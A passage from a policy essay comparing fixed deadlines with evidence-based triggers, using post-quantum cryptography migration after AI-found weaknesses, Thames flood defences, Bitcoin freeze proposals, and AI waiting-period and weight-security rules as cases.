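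A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns allow shorter keys but might also help an attacker.

Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, simple examples of the three kinds of growth give:

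- polynomial, *n*³: about 10⁹ steps
- quasi-polynomial, *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*: about 10³⁰ steps
- exponential, 2ⁿ: about 10³⁰⁸ steps

These figures show how a result can be a great theoretical advance and still be useless to an attacker, though they do not describe Anthropic's algorithm. The NCSC judged that a practical version would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

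The result still deserves some weight. Otto reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, and quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. NIST wants the cryptography community to urgently re-evaluate its projections because AI has become so good at this kind of analysis.

### News that no schedule had planned for

None of the schedules specified which discoveries would change which dates. Vought promised further guidance "as needed", depending on the standards, the risks and the agencies' progress, but he named no event that would require it. So when AI companies reported a mathematical weakness, officials had no prepared response.

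A trigger based on quantum computers would not have helped, because a government watching for better logical qubits or larger factoring records would have seen nothing unusual on the day the companies' models found the weaknesses.

A public hint of the new danger had come on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and to attack a simplified version of AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, but the results showed that AI could find new attacks on algorithms designed by experts. No schedule required anyone to respond to these results.

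Planning only for quantum computers made the calculated dates too late. In the earlier example, where a CRQC could arrive at any time between year 6 and year 26, the chance of arrival reached 10% in year 8, which was the best finish date. Now add a 2% chance each year that someone breaks the old algorithms with mathematics alone. Before year 6 only this second danger matters, so the chance that the threat has arrived by year *D* is:

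- *F*(*D*) = 1 − 0.98ᴰ

This reaches 10% after about 5.2 years, so a danger that seems small in any one year brings the best date forward by almost three years. The 2% is invented, and perhaps nobody could have estimated it well in 2022, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

Governments were lucky that PQC works against both dangers. It replaces the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, so it also protects against a new way of solving those problems on an ordinary computer. If the companies had instead found a weakness in ML-KEM, hurrying to adopt ML-KEM would have been the wrong response.

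### Why people could move faster

The companies' plan to finish in 2027 relies on work that others began long before. Vought describes NIST's development of the new algorithms as a ten-year process, which produced its first standards in 2024. If the same weakness had been discovered in 2016, the NSA could have urged everyone to hurry, but there would have been no standard to adopt.

Agencies had also been making yearly inventories since 2023. According to Vought, the inventories had already identified old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate, so he could tell agencies to prioritize replacing systems that cannot support the new cryptography. Without the inventories, agencies would have had to start by finding out what they owned.

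Purchasing rules make a change of date cheaper. If the NSA brought its 2030 date forward by two years, the military agency with 8,000 routers would have to upgrade or scrap 6,000 of them early instead of 4,000, but without the purchasing rule it would have to upgrade or scrap all 8,000.

The deadline also got some organisations to start migrating. Suppose a migration takes seven years. A bank that began in January 2025 because of the 2035 date can finish at the end of 2031, or sooner if its directors decide to spend more after December's news. A bank that waited for the news and begins in January 2027 will finish at the end of 2033.

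Anthropic and OpenAI can move much faster than either bank because they are young companies that run mostly modern software, so their date is a poor guide to what a power company could achieve. But outsiders can infer from it that the two organisations that know most about the weaknesses were unwilling to leave their own systems unprotected for several more years.

### The danger of hurrying to a new algorithm

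A faster migration leaves less time to discover flaws in the replacement. Anyone who had adopted HAWK early would have had to reconsider in July. Biden's rule against buying PQC products before NIST finished its standards was meant to prevent this kind of mistake. But Anthropic's lattice papers are a reminder that a finished standard can also weaken.

Willison (2026) quotes a more hopeful view from the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break ciphers. The world is replacing its cryptographic algorithms anyway, so it is better to find weak replacements before everyone has installed them. The mathematical problems that survive the attacks will deserve more trust.

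Green's argument holds as long as some of the problems survive. He allows that AI might undermine all of them, or that the world might be what theorists call Minicrypt. In Minicrypt, symmetric encryption and digital signatures work, but two people who have never met cannot agree on a secret key over an open network. One NIST signature standard, SLH-DSA, would still work there because it relies only on hash functions. But nothing could replace ML-KEM, so people would have to go back to sharing keys in advance.

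A hybrid is one way to protect against the more likely case, in which a single algorithm fails. Two computers agree on one secret with an old algorithm and another with a new one, then combine the secrets into a key. An attacker has to break both algorithms to get the key. Suppose the old algorithm has a 30% chance of being broken within ten years and the new one has a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that the hybrid fails in that time is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%.

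AI makes it harder to assume that the two algorithms would fail independently, because one much better model might break both. If there is also a 2% chance of an advance that defeats both, the total risk rises to about 3.5%. That is still lower than the risk of using either alone, but more than twice the risk if failures were independent. Vought allows agencies to use hybrids but warns that they are complicated and take a lot of resources. A hybrid also gives no extra protection once the old algorithm is broken, because security then depends entirely on the new one.

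Officials and vendors have therefore put most of their hopes in crypto-agility. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that "cryptography is developing more quickly than we are used to" and advises organisations to keep pace. Vought wants agencies to be able to switch algorithms easily in every system that they migrate in the priority phases, and describes how to build this in:

- Put the choice of algorithm in a settings file that administrators can change without a new version of the software.
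- Use software libraries that accept new algorithms as add-ons.
- Let the two ends of a connection negotiate which algorithm to use.
- Make sure that the equipment for storing keys can handle several kinds of key.

If a server still accepts an old algorithm, an attacker who can interfere with the negotiation at the start of a connection may trick both sides into choosing it. Vought therefore tells agencies to make sure administrators can switch off algorithms that are no longer acceptable. A poorly configured agile system could be less safe than one with a single good algorithm.

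Agility also requires a second algorithm to switch to. Replacing ML-KEM with another method based on the same kind of lattice might not help if the weakness lies in the lattices. Vought mentions HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a possible future recommendation. If a sensor at the bottom of a well has its algorithm fixed in the chip, someone has to replace the sensor to change the algorithm.

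Even so, the case for moving to the new standards now is strong, because the known weaknesses are in the old algorithms and the lattice attack is still far from practical. An organisation that builds systems it can change will spend less if the new standards fail and be better prepared if someone breaks the old algorithms sooner than the schedule assumes.

### Did the calendar work?

A defender of fixed schedules could cite 2026 as support. Officials brought the most important dates forward when the danger grew, and work done under the old schedule made the new dates more realistic. The British schedule needed no new dates because it already put the most urgent systems first. On this view, nobody had to predict the discovery as long as the move to PQC was already under way.

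Critics of fixed schedules can reply that officials were responding to evidence rather than the calendar, and so were already using triggers they had failed to write down. Google named the technical progress that had changed its date, and the NSA acted after the companies had disclosed their discoveries. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

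The critics are right about December, but "trigger" is too strong a word for what happened, because a capability trigger obliges someone to do something specific. The NSA and the NCSC knew of the same discovery that month, and one called for immediate acceleration while the other kept its timetable. They were advising different audiences, and both responses may have been sensible, but officials reached them by judging the evidence, not by following a rule.

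Judgement let them respond to something nobody had foreseen. A rule written in 2022 would probably have listed qubits and error rates, and so would not have covered a mathematical discovery by an AI model. A broader rule, covering any credible new attack on a widely used algorithm, would have applied, but someone would still have had to decide what counted as credible.

Relying on judgement leaves outsiders unable to tell whether officials acted in time. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses "in recent months" and say they reported them promptly, but the exact dates are secret, so nobody outside can check how long the government took to warn the public. A router manufacturer also cannot know which discovery will move its deadline next.

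The response also depended on the companies' willingness to tell the government. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and that others could always have found the weaknesses. If a foreign intelligence agency had found them first, it would have kept quiet and the schedules would not have changed. The best argument for setting any date is that people who had already migrated would still have been safe.

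Being able to revise a date is not always an advantage. In the same summer, European legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The encryption dates were brought forward because the new evidence indicated danger and powerful companies supported the change. Eight of them, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, publicly backed a faster transition on 2 December. If the next revision could be very expensive for such companies, nothing in the American or British schedules will stop them from asking for a later date.

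It is also too early to say that the faster schedule has succeeded, because the first of the new deadlines for sensitive systems is four years away. So far in 2026, governments have shown that they can change a date within months of new evidence. The work still takes years, and a power company cannot replace its equipment faster just because the NSA has asked it to.

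## Combining dates with triggers

Much of the work of changing encryption is slow but fairly cheap. A power company can list its equipment, rewrite its purchasing contracts and test new software for far less than it would pay to scrap working controllers. A government could therefore set early dates for this preparation and order companies to replace equipment only when it sees a sign of danger. It would also set a final date for replacement, in case nobody sees the sign.

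### What preparation is worth

In the worked example, the threat is equally likely to arrive at any time between year 6 and year 26. Each year of early protection costs 1, and each year of exposure costs 9. The job takes five years. The best fixed date is year 8, which has an expected cost of 9.0.

Suppose that a sign appears two years before the threat and that officials have a 20% chance of missing it. If they have prepared nothing, they finish three years late when they see the sign and five years late when they miss it. If they completed the preparation by year 4, so that only one year of work remains, they finish a year early when they see the sign and a year late when they miss it. The expected costs are:

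- without preparation: 0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 45 = 30.6
- with preparation: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, plus the cost of preparing

Officials have to finish preparing by year 4 because the sign of a threat that arrives in year 6 appears then.

The prepared trigger beats the best fixed date if preparing costs less than 9.0 − 2.6 = 6.4. That is a high limit, roughly the cost of having the complete protection in place six years too soon.

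All this assumes that the last step takes one year, and a company that has never rehearsed the switch does not know how long it would take. If the step took three years, officials who saw the sign would still finish a year late, and the expected cost would be 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 27 = 12.6, which is higher than for the best fixed date.

The miss rate matters much less than it did without preparation. Even if officials missed every sign, they would finish a year late and lose 9, the same as with the best fixed date, though they would also have paid for the preparation. This assumes they notice the threat on the day it arrives.

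### When the threat arrives in secret

A government that builds a CRQC may hide it. Suppose that whenever officials miss the sign, they also fail to notice the machine for its first five years. The last step takes another year, so the exposure lasts six years and costs 54. The expected cost of the prepared trigger rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 54 = 11.6, which makes the fixed date better again.

A final date limits this loss. Suppose officials must complete the last step by year 14 even if they have not seen the sign. The average cost rises from 1 to about 4 in cases where they would see the sign, because they now often finish years too early, but falls from 54 to about 17 in cases where they would miss it. The overall expected cost is 6.6, which beats the best fixed date if preparing costs less than about 2.4.

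If officials always noticed the threat on arrival, even the best final date would save only about 0.2. A final date is worth more when the threat can stay hidden for longer.

Even with preparation and a final date, a trigger does worse than finishing as soon as possible when an adversary is already recording messages that must stay secret for ten years. The prepared trigger loses 84.6 on average, even if nobody hides the machine, while finishing as soon as possible loses 21.25. A trigger would need 11 years' warning to protect everything, so the methods for agreeing on keys should have a fixed date from the start.

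Signatures suit a trigger better, or did until December 2026, when the AI companies' discoveries raised the possibility of forgery without a quantum computer.

### London's flood defences

The sea is rising in the Thames Estuary, and the walls and gates that protect London from storm tides will eventually be too low, but nobody knows when. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for this called Thames Estuary 2100.

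According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency measures changes in the Thames Estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to the people and property on the floodplain.

The largest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river at Woolwich. On current projections, whatever replaces or improves it has to be working by 2070. The agency must choose by 2040, which leaves 30 years for planning, approval and construction. Until then it is keeping all options open, including an upgrade, a new barrier further downstream and land to hold flood water. Waiting until 2040 gives it many more years of measurements before it commits the money.

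Setting a decision point like this takes simple arithmetic. Suppose a wall can protect a city against 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and a higher one takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 10 centimetres during the work, so the city has to decide by the time the rise reaches 40 centimetres. If the sea rises 10 millimetres a year, the city has to decide by 30 centimetres. These figures are invented, but they show why planners have to track the speed of the rise as well as the water level.

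Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed this reasoning into a general method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners first identify the conditions under which each measure would stop working. They then draw the possible routes from one measure to the next, like a metro map, and choose first steps that keep good later routes open. They also decide what to monitor and which readings should trigger a change. If the sea rises faster than expected, they reach the decision points sooner but can still use the same plan.

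The Thames planners began with many options and ruled out those that would not work, would cost too much or would do unacceptable harm to the environment or shipping. Climate London's *APSP Pres 2 Case Study Notes* (2021) reports that four remained as possible pathways.

In 2021 the agency's ten-year review found that sea-level rise had accelerated and that defences were deteriorating faster because of climate change. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes that followed:

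| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's future | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Upgrade defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time needed to plan the downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The agency moved the barrier decision earlier partly because of the water and partly to allow enough time for planning and approval. The downstream deadline did not change, but planning for it now has to begin five to ten years sooner because the agency had underestimated how long planning takes. Reviewing only the threat would not have revealed that error.

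The Thames is an easier case than quantum computing because the sea rises slowly, anyone with a gauge can measure it, and no foreign government can keep it secret. A five-year interval between measurements is short compared with a 30-year lead time, but far too long for an AI model that might gain a dangerous capability within months. Encryption planners can still check their estimates of the work as often as their estimates of the danger, as the Thames planners do.

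### Bitcoin's freeze and its canary

Bitcoin developers are choosing between a date and a trigger for the same threat, with no government to decide for them. Anyone who has a coin's private key can spend the coin. By March 2026, the public keys for over 34% of all bitcoin were visible to everyone, according to *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026). A thief with a CRQC could work out the private keys from these public keys and take the coins. Owners could move their coins to new addresses with post-quantum signatures once the network supports them, but some have lost their keys or stopped paying attention.

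Lopp and colleagues propose to deal with the remaining coins on a schedule. About three years after the network adopts their change, its software would stop accepting payments into vulnerable addresses. Two years after that, anyone spending a coin with an old-style signature would also have to prove they know something a quantum thief is unlikely to know, such as the secret from which a wallet generated its keys.

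The first version, which Lopp (2025) published in *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, was harsher because anyone who failed to upgrade would certainly have lost access to their money. Letting real owners recover their coins makes an unnecessary freeze less harmful, so the best-date formula gives an earlier date.

Nobody knows a recovery method of this kind for the oldest coins. *PACTs* (2026), from the investment firm Paradigm, estimates that wallets thought to belong to Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, contain about 1.1 million bitcoin, worth more than $75 billion. It describes a step that holders of such old coins could take now, without any change to Bitcoin, so that they could still spend their coins after a freeze. The step requires little of holders, but it is useful only if the freeze happens.

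Some people oppose any freeze. In his earlier essay, *Against Allowing Quantum Recovery of Bitcoin*, Lopp quotes the developer Hunter Beast, who would let people with quantum computers return old coins to circulation. In March 2025, Saulo Fonseca argued on the developers' mailing list that announcing a freeze would damage Bitcoin's image and value more than the thefts would. He wanted to let people move their coins without a deadline and leave the rest to luck.

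BitMEX Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, proposed a trigger in *Avoiding An Unnecessary Quantum Freeze* (April 2026). Developers would create an address whose private key nobody knows and put money in it as bait. Only someone with a CRQC could spend that money, so a payment from the address would prove that the attack works. The network could then freeze the vulnerable coins. If no CRQC ever appeared, no owner would lose anything.

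This "canary" needs no forecast and, if the software already contains the freeze, almost no lead time. But it gives no warning before a CRQC exists, and it works only if the attacker claims the reward. *If the Quantum Canary Sings, It’s Too Late* argues that the first owner of a CRQC would probably rather keep reading other countries' messages than reveal the machine for a fairly small reward. Its writer sits on the board of Project Eleven, a company that works on quantum threats to cryptocurrency, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

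A thief could also steal from a large exchange and pass the theft off as an ordinary hack, because a signature made with a stolen key looks like any other. Or the thief could quietly work out the keys to tens of thousands of old addresses, then spend all the coins within about an hour. Lopp and colleagues also warn of such a delay, which they say might last weeks or months.

Watching for quantum computers to break longer and longer keys would not help much either, because Babbush and colleagues warned that the step from short keys to those in actual use might be quick. Ordinary computers have already broken keys of about 117 bits, so sceptics can dismiss quantum results below that length as cheating. Once a quantum computer clearly breaks a longer key, the essay predicts only months of warning, while moving everyone's coins would take years.

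The dated proposal also has a weakness, because its deadlines are not yet tied to calendar dates. They depend on when the network adopts the proposal, and developers have not settled on the post-quantum signature method it requires. If the network adopted it at the start of 2028, the final restriction would begin in 2033, but Lopp and colleagues themselves cite estimates that a CRQC could exist as early as 2027 to 2030.

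Developers could use both rules. A payment from the canary address would start the freeze immediately, because it is strong evidence that a CRQC exists. The scheduled freeze would go ahead even if nobody touched the address, since that would be only weak evidence that no CRQC exists.

### A waiting period for stronger models

For AI, Amodei has proposed a fixed-length delay triggered by a capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants companies to slow down. One of his worries is that AI models might soon build their own successors without people understanding the process.

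His remedy is a waiting period. A company that has a new model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer. He calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

An ordinary if-then commitment delays a model until its safeguards are adequate, so someone has to judge whether they are. Amodei's wait ends on a particular day unless the agency extends it. That makes it easy to plan for and check, but a company could start using a model on day 91 even if nobody yet understood its risks. Someone also has to decide which model to compare a new one against, and when the new one is significantly more capable.

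Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's forecasting model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and estimated that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later, about a third of a year. Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Because both estimates come from the same forecasting model, their agreement adds little confidence.

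Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Gould and Bostock estimate would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between the company's rule and its chief executive's advice to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. The postponement combines a minimum delay with a condition for ending it, which the 14-day rule lacks. In Lifland's model, however, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues.

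VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep competitors out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued, after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, that product liability rather than a system of official approval should discipline AI companies.

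Sacks has a point about the rest of Amodei's plan, which would also require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies. Anthropic can afford these more easily than a start-up can. An agency that can extend one company's wait will also attract lobbyists. The objection is weaker against the wait itself, which mainly slows the companies with the strongest new models. Liability is a poor substitute in the worst cases, because a court acts after the harm and a developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds its whole value.

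### How to write a combined rule

Suppose a legislature wants to stop thieves from taking the weights of dangerous AI models, and the strongest protection is a sealed computing centre that makes research slower and far more expensive. The legislators could write their rule in six steps.

1. **Find out whether harm is already under way.** A thief who copies a harmless model today might later train it to do something dangerous, just as a spy can store messages to read later. Basic security for every large model should therefore have the earliest date that developers can meet, with no trigger.

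2. **Set dates for slow or cheap preparation.** Developers might have until the end of 2027 to choose a site, train staff and rehearse moving a model into it. Passing the law is also preparation. During a debate about AI regulation in California, Transformer pointed out that new legislation could take 24 months after a model crossed a threshold. At the doubling rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

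3. **Choose triggers for the expensive step.** The legislators should work backwards from how long the rehearsal took, not from how long developers hoped it would take. If moving a model takes two months and tests happen every month, the trigger has to give at least three months' warning. Several different signs should each be enough, because the first one may come from somewhere unexpected, as the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 did.

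4. **Name the judge.** The judge should lose nothing by deciding that a model has crossed the threshold, which rules out the developer. An inspector needs access to unreleased models, a deadline for each decision and the power to enforce it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of outside AI evaluators with bank regulators, because bank regulators have an effect only when serious government penalties back them up.

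5. **Put reviews on the calendar.** Inspectors might test models every month, while the legislature reviews the thresholds every six months and the preparation every year. Each review should ask whether the work still takes as long as people thought, as the Thames planners did. It should also ask whether anyone has found a new route to the same harm.

6. **Decide what happens if nobody can tell.** If a missed danger costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the inspector should order the move whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 10%. An inconclusive test would then count as a positive one unless the inspector can show that the chance is lower. The law also needs a final date, perhaps 1 January 2031, by which every model above a certain size must be in a sealed centre even if no test has ever raised an alarm. Legislators could bring that date forward on any credible warning,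 but could postpone it only after publishing evidence that the danger is further away. A developer that is merely unprepared could apply for a temporary exception of its own, which would leave the date in force for everyone else.
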